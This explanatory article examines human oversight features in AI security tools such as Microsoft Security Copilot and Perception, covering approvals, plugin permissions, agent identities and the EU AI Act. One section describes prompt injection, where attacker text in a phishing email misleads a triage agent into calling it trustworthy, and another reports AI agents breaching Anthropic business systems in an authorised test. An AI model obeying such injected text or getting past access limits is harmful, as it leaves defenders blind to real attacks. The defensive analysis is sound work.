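# Human oversight features in AI security tools: process logs, editable prompts and administrator control of plugins

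## What AI security tools do and where people can step in

AI security tools use large language models to help organisations find and stop attacks on their computers and accounts. These models are trained on large amounts of text to predict words in sequence. Some tools answer questions that a person types, while others investigate on their own and can then block an account or disconnect a laptop from the network. The companies that sell them say that people stay in control, and cite features that support this: a visible list of the tool's steps, buttons to cancel or rerun a request, a pause for approval before an action, and settings that let an administrator limit what the tool can reach. Microsoft Security Copilot has all of these. Microsoft Perception, a newer product, relies more heavily on approvals because its agents can do more without a person.

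Most users of these tools work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. They spend most of their day handling alerts, which are notices from a monitoring product or a colleague that something may be wrong. Triage means deciding which alerts are real threats and which the team can close.

Suppose an employee receives an email that seems to come from the payroll department and asks her to sign in through a link to confirm her bank details. She reports it as phishing, a message designed to trick her into giving up a password or other secret. Her report creates an alert for an analyst to judge. If the analyst judges a genuine payroll notice malicious, which is a false positive, the SOC may delete a notice that staff needed, and somebody will probably complain. A false negative occurs when the analyst judges an attack harmless.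 The alert closes, copies of the message stay in other inboxes, and nobody has a reason to look again until an attacker uses a stolen password.

SOCs buy AI tools mainly because they have too many alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, and cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep up. Many organisations never investigate nearly half of their alerts. An attack that nobody looks at does the same damage as one that an analyst wrongly closes, so it would be unfair to compare an AI tool only with a careful analyst who has an hour for every email.

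### One prompt through Security Copilot

Security Copilot is at heart an assistant: it answers when a person prompts it, in ordinary language, either in its own web portal or in a side panel inside other Microsoft security products. It draws on plugins, which are connections that let it read from, or act on, another product or data source. Microsoft sets out the path of a prompt in its training material, and the application card for the product, in which Microsoft describes its uses and limits, supplies most of the controls along the way. For the payroll email the path runs like this:

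1. The analyst submits a prompt, for instance a request to summarise the incident and assess the link. The wording is the analyst's first control. Microsoft advises putting in details such as an incident number, the name of a machine or a time range.
2. The prompt goes to the orchestrator, the part of Security Copilot that works out how to answer. It builds a plan from the capabilities available to it. An administrator has already had a say by this point, because the orchestrator can plan only with plugins that someone has enabled.
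3. Security Copilot carries out the plan, and plugins fetch the data: the alert record, perhaps, and any threat intelligence about the sender. The user's own permissions cap what comes back. Meanwhile the process log, a list of the steps so far, appears on the screen, and the analyst can cancel.
4. The language model combines the prompt with the data and drafts an answer.
5. Automatic checks run on the draft. They cover security, privacy, compliance and Microsoft's rules for responsible AI, and Security Copilot may call plugins again to tie the answer more closely to the data.
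6. The analyst receives the answer and can edit the prompt, rerun it, delete it or simply disregard the result. Feedback buttons send a rating to Microsoft, which may improve the product later but leaves this answer as it is.

After a session ends, owners (the people who set Security Copilot's rules for the organisation) can open a usage dashboard to see who started the session and which plugins it used.

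The process log is the feature that comes closest to letting users watch the tool work. In Microsoft's example, the log names the capability that Security Copilot chose, Incident Analysis, and records that the output went through safety checks. Microsoft displays this so that users can judge whether the answer came from a trusted source. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right, because a model can use the correct incident record and still get the sender's domain wrong. The record of safety checks doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Microsoft warns that responses can be inaccurate, incomplete or outdated, and tells users to validate critical outputs.

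Every control the analyst has on this path is also optional, and the tool gives its answer whether or not anyone has read the log. But the tool only displays the answer. The analyst or someone else still has to take any action that follows, such as deleting an email, so a person can catch the model's mistake before it does harm, even without a special oversight feature.

### Assistants, agents and Microsoft Perception

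Agents remove some of that protection. An agent carries out several steps towards a goal, sometimes without a prompt for each one. An assistant examines the payroll email only after an analyst opens the report and asks about it. An agent can pick up the report when it arrives, look up the sender, examine the link, reach a verdict and propose deleting every copy of the message.

A single product can combine the two. Security Copilot also has agents, including a Phishing Triage Agent, which Microsoft describes as ranging from simple prompt-and-response tools to "semi-autonomous workflows with human oversight". According to the same application card, an appropriate user or administrator must approve the actions these agents perform. Each agent also works under an identity, a credential that determines which data it can access. The administrator who sets up the agent either creates a dedicated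 identity or lets the agent inherit the credentials of the person configuring it.

A person is "in the loop" if the agent must wait for them to approve each action, and "on the loop" if the agent acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. If the person is busy or asleep, an agent that needs approval leaves a suspected phishing email in everyone's inbox, while one that needs no approval deletes it, even if it is really a payroll notice.

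Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) introduced Perception in July, under the name Project Perception, as three teams of agents. Red agents look for ways to break in before an attacker finds them. Blue agents triage alerts and investigate. Green agents make repairs and harden systems, which means changing settings so that the same attack would fail next time. The colours are common security terminology, as Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft’s Latest Security Play*. The agents run on a harness, software that assigns work to agents and models. They act on the outside world through what Microsoft calls actuators, the mechanisms that turn a decision into a change such as containing a threat. Playbooks coordinate the agents to achieve one result, and a security team can either choose a playbook or describe in a chat what it needs.

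It is unclear how far the green agents act on their own. In the July announcement they take corrective actions. Microsoft's current product page describes them in one place as remediating and hardening, and in another as prioritising risks and recommending actions. The difference matters for oversight because a person still has to carry out a recommendation. A customer would have to check the particular agent's configuration to see which applies. The first agents out of preview mostly investigate. When Perception became generally available in November, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) listed four blue agents and a Recon Agent, with the integrations and a function called vulnerability shielding still in preview.

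Perception puts people both on the loop and in the loop. According to Microsoft (2026), customers can set triggers that start the triage and investigation agents before an analyst opens the alert, and the agents can work on several attacks in parallel. A person is at most on the loop for this work. Microsoft says the agents ask for approval before critical actions, such as isolating a device, which puts the person back in the loop. The configuration determines which actions count as critical.

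This arrangement can miss false negatives because approval requests are tied to actions. If an agent wrongly judges the payroll email harmless, it may propose no action, and no one is asked to approve anything. The frequency of such errors matters because, by Microsoft's figures, the Triage Agent can now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue of Microsoft Defender, its threat-detection product. That figure measures coverage, not how many verdicts were right. The agent does explain its reasoning, which gives analysts something to check if they decide to review closed alerts.

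Microsoft argues that the speed of attacks justifies accepting this. It describes a phishing campaign from a year ago that took about fourteen days, and comparable recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Vendors choose such examples to sell automation, but a reviewer who took two hours to answer an approval request would still have responded too late to help in the 85-minute case.

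Microsoft calls Security Copilot "AI that assists" and Perception "AI that acts", describes them as complementary, and charges for them separately. In a post on its community site, Microsoft says Security Copilot helps analysts ask questions, summarise, investigate and report, while Perception coordinates the defence as a whole. A third system, MDASH, finds flaws in software and passes its findings to Perception. The slogans reflect each product's emphasis but don't reliably show what it is permitted to do, since Security Copilot also has agents and Perception also has a chat window.

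### Three things "human in the loop" can mean

Vendors, regulators and customers use the phrase "human in the loop" to make at least three claims. The first is that a control exists, such as a working approval button. The second is that people use it, for example when an analyst opens the evidence on the payroll email before pressing the button. The third and most demanding is that using it changes the outcome, because analysts reject wrong proposals that would otherwise have gone through. Each claim can be true without the next. An analyst may approve everything unread, or read everything carefully and still miss the tool's mistakes.

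The most common explanation for reviews that look careful but change nothing is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. Microsoft warns Security Copilot's users about a similar problem, which it calls overreliance, and says it can lead to missed threats, wrong conclusions about incidents and misguided policy changes. Microsoft attributes overreliance mainly to AI mistakes that may be hard to detect, but that is only part of the problem. Better evidence would help an analyst who could not have known that a link was malicious, but adding another panel of evidence may do very little if the analyst already had the evidence on screen and accepted the tool's verdict anyway.

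According to the United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026), Microsoft has documented that Perception users can review an agent's reasoning, approve or reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop a session. The assessment calls approval workflows and audit logs "the scaffolding of governance, not proof that the scaffolding holds", and urges buyers to test approvals during realistic incidents instead of demonstrations. It was written in the first days of the August preview, when there was little record of the product in use. Its distinction between documented and proven controls also applies to Security Copilot's process log.

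The following sections therefore apply all three tests to each feature, and each test needs different evidence. Product documentation can establish that a control exists, and usage records can show whether anyone uses it. Testing whether it changes outcomes requires measuring the catch rate, the share of the tool's mistakes that a human reviewer detects, with and without the feature.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

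The European Union's AI Act contains one of the more precise official lists of what a human overseer should be able to do. The list covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most security tools, but it is still a good checklist. The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them have five abilities, as appropriate and proportionate. The table pairs each ability with the nearest feature in Microsoft's two products.

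| Ability under Article 14 | Nearest features |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Security Copilot's published limitations, process log and usage dashboard; Perception's logged agent activity |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Microsoft's written warning about overreliance; notices that AI produced the content |
| Interpret the output correctly | Cited sources; the process log; a node map of the steps in an agent's workflow; the Triage Agent's explanation of its verdict |
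| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Ignoring an answer; editing or rerunning the prompt; rejecting an approval request |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Cancelling a prompt; stopping a Perception session |

Some matches are closer than others. Cancelling a prompt in Security Copilot is safe because a half-written answer does no harm. Stopping an agent midway through a series of changes may not leave a "safe state", since half the copies of an email may be gone and one account locked. "Reverse" is also hard to satisfy, because rejecting a proposal prevents an action but doesn't undo one that an agent has already taken. UNU tells buyers to ask whether Perception can roll changes back.

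The feature that addresses automation bias is the weakest, since it is only a warning in a document. Part of the difficulty is legal. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the provision, examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. It finds that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An analyst who knows about automation bias may still defer to the tool when 300 alerts are left in the queue.

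Administrators' control over plugins is not in the table because it matches none of the five abilities. It fits better under another paragraph of Article 14, which allows oversight measures built in by the provider and measures put in place by the deployer, the organisation using the system. An administrator who disconnects a data source or withholds a permission reduces what the overseers have to watch. Article 14 treats oversight as a remedy for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

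These requirements bind the maker of a security tool only if the tool is classified as high-risk. One way a tool can qualify is as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid or a large data centre. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, rules this out for most security products because it states that components intended solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance treats an AI system that monitors an energy grid's networks for intrusions as not high-risk, but a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown as high-risk.

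Vendors have reason to be cautious about relying on this exemption. A recital guides interpretation but is not itself a rule, and the Commission's guidelines on the subject are still drafts. The exemption also concerns only critical infrastructure. The Act's Annex III lists other high-risk uses, including the monitoring and evaluation of employees, so a tool that scores staff for insider risk would need separate analysis. The exempt system in the Commission's example alerts security personnel and operates independently of the equipment that controls the physical grid. An agent that can isolate a machine on which that equipment depends differs from this example, though its maker could argue that its purpose is still cybersecurity. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), strengthens that argument because, under its recitals, the test of a safety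 function is whether the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.

The same law postponed Article 14 and the other high-risk obligations for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

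## Controlling which plugins and data the tool can reach

Plugin settings take effect before anyone types a prompt, and Security Copilot cannot use a plugin that an owner has withheld. These settings follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a user or tool only the access its task requires. Owners apply it by deciding who may add a custom plugin for their own use, who may publish one to everybody, which preinstalled plugins contributors may use, and which identity each agent runs under.

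An "owners only" setting can admit people whom the SOC has never thought of as owners, so the list of owners is worth checking first. Microsoft lets several administrator roles inherit ownership automatically, including Global Administrator, Security Administrator and Billing Administrator. A Billing Administrator may never have investigated an alert. In a workspace, which is a separate area of Security Copilot with its own settings, only the roles selected for that workspace pass on ownership.

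### Custom plugins

An organisation adds a custom plugin by uploading a file that describes the connection or pasting a link to one. A plugin might, for example, let Security Copilot look up laptops in an in-house equipment register. By default, only owners can add custom plugins. On the plugin settings page, owners choose who can add plugins to their own sessions and, separately, who can publish them to everyone. Owners can let contributors publish plugins only after letting them add plugins to their own sessions.

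Letting contributors add their own plugins saves time, because analysts know best which data they are missing and can try out a connection without waiting for an owner. But a custom plugin can send details of an investigation to an outside service that nobody has examined. Microsoft's *Configure plugin settings in Security Copilot* describes a compromise at a fictional company called Contoso. Security architects there may add plugins in a sandbox, a workspace for experiments, while only owners may add them in the workspaces of the SOC and the compliance team. Even in the sandbox, only the owner can publish plugins. This limit on publishing seems right for most organisations, because a bad plugin affects only one person's sessions until it is published, when it can affect everybody's.

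The sandbox may be less isolated than the example suggests. On the settings page, Microsoft describes the publishing control as covering users "in this workspace", but a few lines later as covering the whole organisation. Before relying on the separation, an owner should publish something harmless from the sandbox and check whether it appears in the SOC's workspace.

Microsoft tells owners to make sure that published plugins are "fully vetted" and suggests trying them with a single user first, but lets customers decide what vetting involves. A trial shows that a plugin works, but may not reveal other things that affect its safety, such as who runs the service it connects to, whether it can change records or only read them, whose credentials it uses, and how much of the analyst's prompt it passes on. Contributors can switch an owner's published plugin on or off but can't edit it. This protects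 the definition the owner vetted, but doesn't prevent later changes to the service behind the plugin. If the owner added the plugin by link, someone should also check whether editing the linked file changes the plugin.

By default, contributors can bring in data without a plugin by uploading files for Security Copilot to consult. Owners can turn uploads off, but only for everyone, including themselves.

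### Preinstalled plugins

Security Copilot comes with plugins for Microsoft's security products, other companies' services and some public websites. All owners and contributors can use them by default, but an owner can restrict any plugin to owners. The Microsoft plugins generally return only what the user could already look up, so there is less reason to restrict them. Restricting plugins for outside services is more important, because a service's operator could learn what the SOC is investigating from a query about a suspicious address.

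A restriction applies immediately to every user and also affects other products. In Microsoft's example, an analyst uses Security Copilot inside Defender. If an owner restricts the Defender plugin and the plugin that turns ordinary language into KQL, the language for searching Microsoft's logs, the analyst loses Copilot features inside Defender, even though the analyst's Defender permissions haven't changed. An owner who restricts plugins during an incident could therefore disable features the SOC is using. Microsoft advises warning users beforehand.

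Once an owner has restricted any plugin, new preinstalled plugins are available only to owners until someone changes the setting. This is the safer default, but an analyst who reads about a new plugin months later may find it marked as restricted even though no owner decided to restrict it. Microsoft says custom plugins that a user can't access don't appear in the list at all, so the analyst can't tell that any are missing.

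### On-behalf-of access

Security Copilot normally fetches data with on-behalf-of access, which means it signs in to the other product as the analyst who asked the question and has only that analyst's permissions there. Suppose an analyst called Ruth wants to see recent sign-ins to the account of the employee who reported the payroll email. Her contributor role lets her open a session but, according to Microsoft, doesn't give her access to security data. Security Copilot sends her request through the plugin for Microsoft Sentinel, which stores the logs, and Sentinel returns its records only if Ruth also has a role there, such as Microsoft Sentinel Reader. To ask about the employee's laptop, she would also need a role in Intune, Microsoft's product for managing devices.

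Opening a Microsoft plugin to contributors therefore doesn't give Ruth any data she couldn't already see. However, Microsoft warns that misaligned roles can lead to incomplete results. If Ruth's role is set incorrectly and a search finds no suspicious sign-ins, she may have trouble telling whether there were none or whether she isn't allowed to see them.

This protection does not apply to plugins with their own sign-in arrangements. Microsoft notes that those arrangements, rather than on-behalf-of access, determine what data the plugin returns. A custom plugin that connects with a shared key, for instance, might return the same records to every user, so it is worth asking about credentials during vetting.

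Sharing a session also bypasses the limits. Ruth can send a colleague a link to her session, and Security Copilot doesn't check whether the colleague has access to the products that supplied the answers. According to Microsoft, the colleague needs only the contributor role and sees every prompt and response in the session, no matter when Ruth shared it. The colleague can't give others access by forwarding the link.

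### Which identity an agent runs under

An agent that starts automatically overnight has no signed-in analyst whose permissions it can use. Some agents work only when a signed-in person asks, using permissions that the person delegates to them. Microsoft calls these "assistive agents", as quoted by Graeber of the security company Red Canary. Other agents run either on an existing user's account or under a dedicated identity, to which the person setting up the agent grants specific permissions.

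Microsoft recommends the dedicated identity because it makes the agent's activity easier to audit and limits the damage if an attacker gets the credentials. An existing account is convenient if it already has the right permissions, but it may also have many others. If a security administrator connects an agent to their own account, the agent gets all of the administrator's permissions, including those its task doesn't require and any the administrator is given later.

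Customers can't always choose dedicated identities, because Microsoft offers these only for its own agents. Agents from partner companies, which a customer probably knows less about, run on a user's account. According to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*, a Global Administrator must first approve the permissions of any partner agent that uses data from Microsoft products. An owner or contributor then picks the account, which should have only the permissions the agent needs. Microsoft lists at least one of its own agents, which writes threat intelligence briefings, as requiring both a user account and a new agent identity. Owners and contributors can also change an agent's identity later, so someone should recheck it periodically.

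The differences matter when Ruth finds a sign-in from an unfamiliar country and somebody has to disable the employee's account. Ruth has permission to read the logs but not to disable accounts. The table applies if the organisation has a plugin that can disable them.

| Arrangement | Reading the logs | Disabling the account |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth prompts Security Copilot, which acts on her behalf | Yes, but only logs she can read herself | No |
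| An agent runs on Ruth's account | Yes, the same logs as Ruth, including when she is away | No |
| An agent has its own identity with read-only permissions | Yes, whatever its permissions cover, which may be more than Ruth can read | No |
| An agent has its own identity with permission to disable accounts | Yes, if its permissions also cover the logs | Yes, although Ruth can't |
| An agent runs on the account of the security administrator who set it up | Yes, everything the administrator can read | Yes, if the administrator can, along with the administrator's other powers |

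If an agent can disable accounts and Ruth's role lets her run it, she can use it to disable accounts even if she isn't allowed to do so herself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The organisation may want this, since an analyst on the night shift could then get an account locked without waking an administrator. But someone should decide that deliberately, and should consider requiring an approval request before the agent disables an account.

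### Plugins that agents enable

When someone sets up an agent, Microsoft automatically enables the plugins it needs for that agent only, so the plugins available to people don't change. An owner who restricts a plugin to owners may not realize that an agent can still use it until the agent is disabled.

It is not entirely clear how the rule fits with workspaces. Microsoft also says in its training material that each workspace controls which plugins its agents can use, which suggests that a workspace's settings do constrain the agents. An owner can find out whether this is true of a particular agent by restricting a plugin it needs in a sandbox, setting the agent up there and watching what it does.

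Microsoft's documentation is contradictory on whether agents support plugins. In its FAQ on agents, Microsoft states that they "don't support plugins", but its setup instructions include plugins among an agent's parameters, and its list of agents has an entry for the plugins that the briefing agent uses. The FAQ is probably out of date. It covers six agents in public preview and testing from the earlier private preview, whereas the setup instructions also cover partner agents and a store that sells them. An owner who relied on the FAQ would conclude that plugin settings don't apply to agents, and might never review what an agent had enabled. The agent's own setup page is the safest source.

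### How OpenAI divides the same decisions

OpenAI gives administrators of ChatGPT workspaces finer controls, though it uses different terms. An "app" is a connection to another product, and a "plugin" is a bundle that can contain apps and written instructions for particular tasks. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate settings for who may use an app, which of its actions are available and when ChatGPT must ask before acting.

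An administrator could let the whole SOC use an email app, turn on the actions that read messages but not those that delete them, and still have ChatGPT ask before each read. ChatGPT can instead ask only before making changes, or only before riskier actions. For some apps, an administrator can let it perform every available action without asking, which OpenAI says carries elevated risk.

Security Copilot's plugin page has no equivalent split. A preinstalled plugin is open to all users or to owners only, and a person's roles in the other product determine what they can read or change through it. This works if the organisation manages those roles well, but it doesn't help when an analyst should be able to delete messages and their AI tool should not. OpenAI's arrangement can block the tool from deleting messages while still letting the analyst do so.

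OpenAI also lets administrators choose in advance how to handle actions later added to an app. They can enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none, which can keep an update from giving a app vetted as read-only the ability to delete data. Some apps don't offer these controls. New apps generally start disabled for Enterprise and Edu customers, although new workspaces come with a selected set already enabled. For Business customers, apps are enabled by default.

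OpenAI, like Microsoft, applies different rules to agents. The settings for when ChatGPT must ask the user apply only to conversations. In a Workspace Agent, OpenAI's version for organisations, the person who builds the agent decides which actions it has and when it asks. Setting every app to "always ask" therefore does not ensure that agents will ask. OpenAI advises administrators to test one permitted item and one restricted item with fresh requests after any change. Security Copilot's owners could use the same test.

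### Why access limits work when nobody is watching

Suppose Ruth, at the end of a long shift, approves everything unread, including an agent's mistaken proposal to disable the finance director's account. If the agent has read-only permissions, the account stays open because the system that holds the accounts checks permissions when the request arrives and refuses it. It does so whether the request came from a model's error or an attacker's manipulation. Automation bias doesn't affect this check because no person is judging the agent's output.

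Testing an access limit is also much easier than measuring reviewers' catch rate. An owner can sign in with Ruth's permissions and ask the tool to disable a test account. If the request fails, the limit works in that configuration. The test doesn't measure how many organisations set such limits, and some may never have visited the settings page because every preinstalled plugin is open by default.

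Limits block correct actions along with wrong ones. In the 85-minute phishing campaign that Microsoft described, an agent without permission to delete messages would have had to leave them for a person. Missing data can also cause errors. An agent that can't read sign-in logs may call the payroll email harmless because it can't see the evidence of a stolen password. Least privilege therefore requires the owner to work out what the task needs, because removing as much access as possible can make the tool worse at finding attacks.

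### Hostile text in permitted data

Read-only access also carries risks. According to *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026), an AI-written query that changes nothing can still scan far too much data, run up costs, expose sensitive fields or lead to a misleading interpretation. The paper also points out that attackers write some of the text in security records, which can include command lines, web addresses, file names and email subjects. A tool should treat this text as evidence, but a language model may instead follow it as instructions, a problem known as prompt injection.

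Vetting plugins can't remove this problem because a security tool has to read what attackers write. The phishing email Ruth wants examined can contain text intended to make the model report that the sender is trustworthy, even if Microsoft built the plugin that fetches it and the owner configured the plugin correctly. If this works, the result is a false negative, which the agent needs no permission to produce. Ordinary false information, such as an outdated threat report that lists a dangerous address as safe, can have the same result without any attack on the model.

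Limited permissions reduce what an attacker can gain. A misled agent that can only read and report may give Ruth a wrong verdict, while one that can also send email or change accounts could do direct harm. LexBlog recommends treating AI agents like privileged users, with carefully separated permissions, and suggests that customers require vendors by contract to test for prompt injection. An organisation could, for example, give the agent that reads reported emails no power over accounts and have it pass its findings to a person who has that power. The separation is weaker if the findings go to a second agent, because they may include the hostile text.

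De La Cruz and colleagues propose a query broker as a further barrier, software that sits between the model and the data. The model proposes a search, and the broker checks it against approved templates and policies before running it with read-only access. The broker also limits the time range and the number of rows, and sensitive searches wait for a person's approval. This would help most with excessive searches and exposed data. It can't guarantee that the model will correctly interpret an attacker's text returned by an approved search. The broker is still a design, and the researchers claim that it is plausible, not that they have shown it works across SOCs in production.

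### When a trusted supplier is breached

A plugin can pass every check and become dangerous later if someone breaks into the company that runs it. This happened in 2025 to customers of Salesloft, which makes Drift, an AI chatbot that companies use on their websites to find sales leads. Drift connects to other software much as a plugin does, though it is not a security tool. It uses tokens, stored credentials that let one program into another without a password. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* traces the breach to Salesloft's own development platform, which attackers entered between March and June.

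From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. They did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that they had also stolen tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, and had read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Konthalapally's *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue*, the attackers compromised the Salesforce systems of more than 700 organisations.

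The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) lost customers' contact details and the text of support cases in the Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise. Customers sometimes paste credentials into such messages. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reports that the attackers obtained 104 Cloudflare tokens this way. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. According to Salesforce Ben, copying the text took just over three minutes, and Cloudflare learned of the breach only after the attackers had finished.

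Requiring approval in the chatbot or restricting it to a few trusted employees would not have stopped this, because the attackers took the chatbot's tokens and used them directly on Salesforce, bypassing the chatbot's own controls. The settings that could limit them were in Salesforce. Attackers also tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce system of Okta, which sells sign-in software, and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* gives most of the credit to a rule that restricted which internet addresses could connect. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* says the company's controls also protected it when attackers stole tokens through another supplier, Gainsight, from October 2025. Okta has a commercial interest in such stories, but it is easy to see why the rule would help, since a stolen token is much less useful if it works only from approved addresses.

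Narrower permissions would probably have helped Cloudflare too. A chatbot that finds sales leads presumably needs contact records, but there is less obvious reason for its token to give access to the text of support cases. Owners of AI security tools can check whether each plugin needs all the data it can reach. When they stop using a plugin, they should also withdraw its credentials in the connected product, because turning a feature off in the AI tool may not do so. OpenAI, for instance, warns that changing its policy on new actions does not revoke consent already given to the connected product.

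The intrusion into business systems at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is harder to learn from. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into those systems within 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT, during a test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Cathedral said they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

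Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of systems but said they never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had overstated the national security implications. As of Chowdhary's report, nobody had named the software or the flaws involved, so it is impossible to identify the setting that would have kept the agents out. Anthropic's account is consistent with its business software being well separated from its models, but the agents may not have tried to go further, since Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

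## Deciding which actions wait for a person's approval

Permissions determine what an agent can do. Someone must also decide which permitted actions the agent takes immediately and which need a person's approval first. Requiring approval for every action means that reviewers delay the work and may stop reading the requests, but with no approval step, a wrong verdict can take a server offline before anyone has seen it.

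*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels of autonomy, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars, to decide which actions wait for a person's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Reads the logs and blocks addresses by hand |
| 1 | Scores alerts and recommends actions | Makes every decision |
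| 2 | Runs routine steps and proposes critical ones | Approves or rejects, for example before the AI isolates a critical server |
| 3 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates infected machines | Supervises, and steps in when the AI flags something uncertain or new |
| 4 | Handles whole incidents, including recovery | Audits the results and sets policy |

A product can be at several levels at once, so it makes more sense to choose a level for each action. Perception's agents, for instance, investigate without asking but request approval before they isolate a device.

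Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula in which autonomy falls as a task becomes more complex or risky, and rises with trust in the AI. Using it directly to set approvals would be unwise. It gives a fully trusted tool full autonomy however risky the task is, and a tool can gain some of that trust by explaining itself well, even if its explanations are wrong. The formula also leaves out the harm delay can cause, which is the main reason to let an agent act alone.

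Approval requests share a task between the analyst and the tool, and analysts may not want to work that way. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 SOC analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred either to do the work entirely themselves or to automate it fully, and had little interest in sharing it. These preferences don't show which arrangement catches more mistakes, but analysts who dislike sharing a task may well treat approval requests as a chore, which is a reason to use few of them.

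### Sorting the actions

"Isolate a device" can mean disconnecting a spare laptop or the server that runs payroll, so a SOC should sort actions together with their targets. Four questions cover most of what matters:

1. **Reversibility.** Can someone restore the earlier state, and how soon would anyone notice that they should?
2. **People affected.** Would a mistake stop one employee working, or the whole company?
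3. **Cost of an error.** What would the mistake cost in lost work, lost data or repairs?
4. **Cost of delay.** What could an attacker do with each extra minute? The answer may be very different on a quiet day and during an attack.

The table applies these questions to some common actions. The last column is a starting point, and a hospital and a software company could reasonably disagree about it.

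| Action | If the agent is wrong | If the action waits | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known malicious web address | Little happens, and one change restores access | Staff may open the link | The agent acts alone |
| Isolate one laptop during an attack | One person can't work and soon complains | The attacker may reach other machines | The agent acts, and a person reviews within minutes |
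| Isolate a server that hundreds of people use | Hundreds can't work | The attacker may copy or destroy data | Approval, if someone can answer quickly |
| Permanently delete every copy of a reported email | Staff lose a notice they needed | Little, if the agent has already moved the copies to quarantine | Approval |
| Close an alert as harmless | An attack continues unnoticed | Almost nothing | The agent acts alone on low-risk alerts, and a person checks a sample |
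| Change the sign-in rules for everyone | The whole company may be locked out | Usually little | A person makes the change |

These starting points are close to the advice in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026). The article recommends human approval for actions that could alter protections or affect production systems (those an organisation depends on for daily work). Microsoft tells Perception customers to start with low-risk uses and expand automation as their confidence grows.

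A tool that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would make very few requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models. About 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified each action separately, which can miss the effects an action has before someone reverses it.

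### Why a closed alert is hard to reverse

In the FAQ on its six early Security Copilot agents, Microsoft says that none of them takes an action that can't be undone. Three of the agents change the status of alerts or incidents, and Microsoft says these changes are easy to reverse. Another agent assembles a group of software patches but doesn't install them.

This is true of the record in the alert queue, but not of the attack. Suppose the phishing agent wrongly closes the alert about the payroll email at 9:00. At 9:40 the attacker signs in with the employee's stolen password. At 14:00 an analyst reviewing closed alerts spots the mistake and reopens this one. The alert now has the same status as it had before 9:00, but the attacker has had more than four hours in the account. The phishing campaign that Microsoft timed at 85 minutes would have finished before the analyst reopened the alert.

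Wrongly isolating a laptop is easier to put right than wrongly closing an alert, even though it looks more drastic, because the laptop's owner will call the help desk. It is therefore safer to treat an action as reversible only if someone is likely to notice a mistake and undo it before it does serious harm. Closing an alert fails this test unless a person checks closed alerts soon afterwards, because nobody will call to report a missing one.

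Requiring a person to approve every alert closure would be impractical in a large SOC. If an organisation receives 3,000 alerts a day and an agent handles 80% of them, spending five minutes reviewing each of those would take 200 hours of staff time a day. The SOC could instead require approval before the agent closes alerts about administrators' accounts, and have analysts check a random sample of the rest on the same day.

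### When approval is worth the wait

When it isn't clear whether an action should need approval, it helps to compare the expected losses with and without review. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposed action is right, and *C* the loss from carrying out a wrong one. If the agent acts alone, its mistakes cause an average loss of (1 − *p*)*C* per action. A reviewer who catches a fraction *r* of the mistakes reduces that loss by (1 − *p*)*rC*.

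Review has a price too. The reviewer's time costs *k*. The action also waits for *t* minutes, and if the action is right, the attack does *L* of damage in each of them. Delaying a wrong action does no such harm, so the average cost of the wait is *pLt*. Approval is worth requiring when

(1 − *p*)*rC* > *pLt* + *k*

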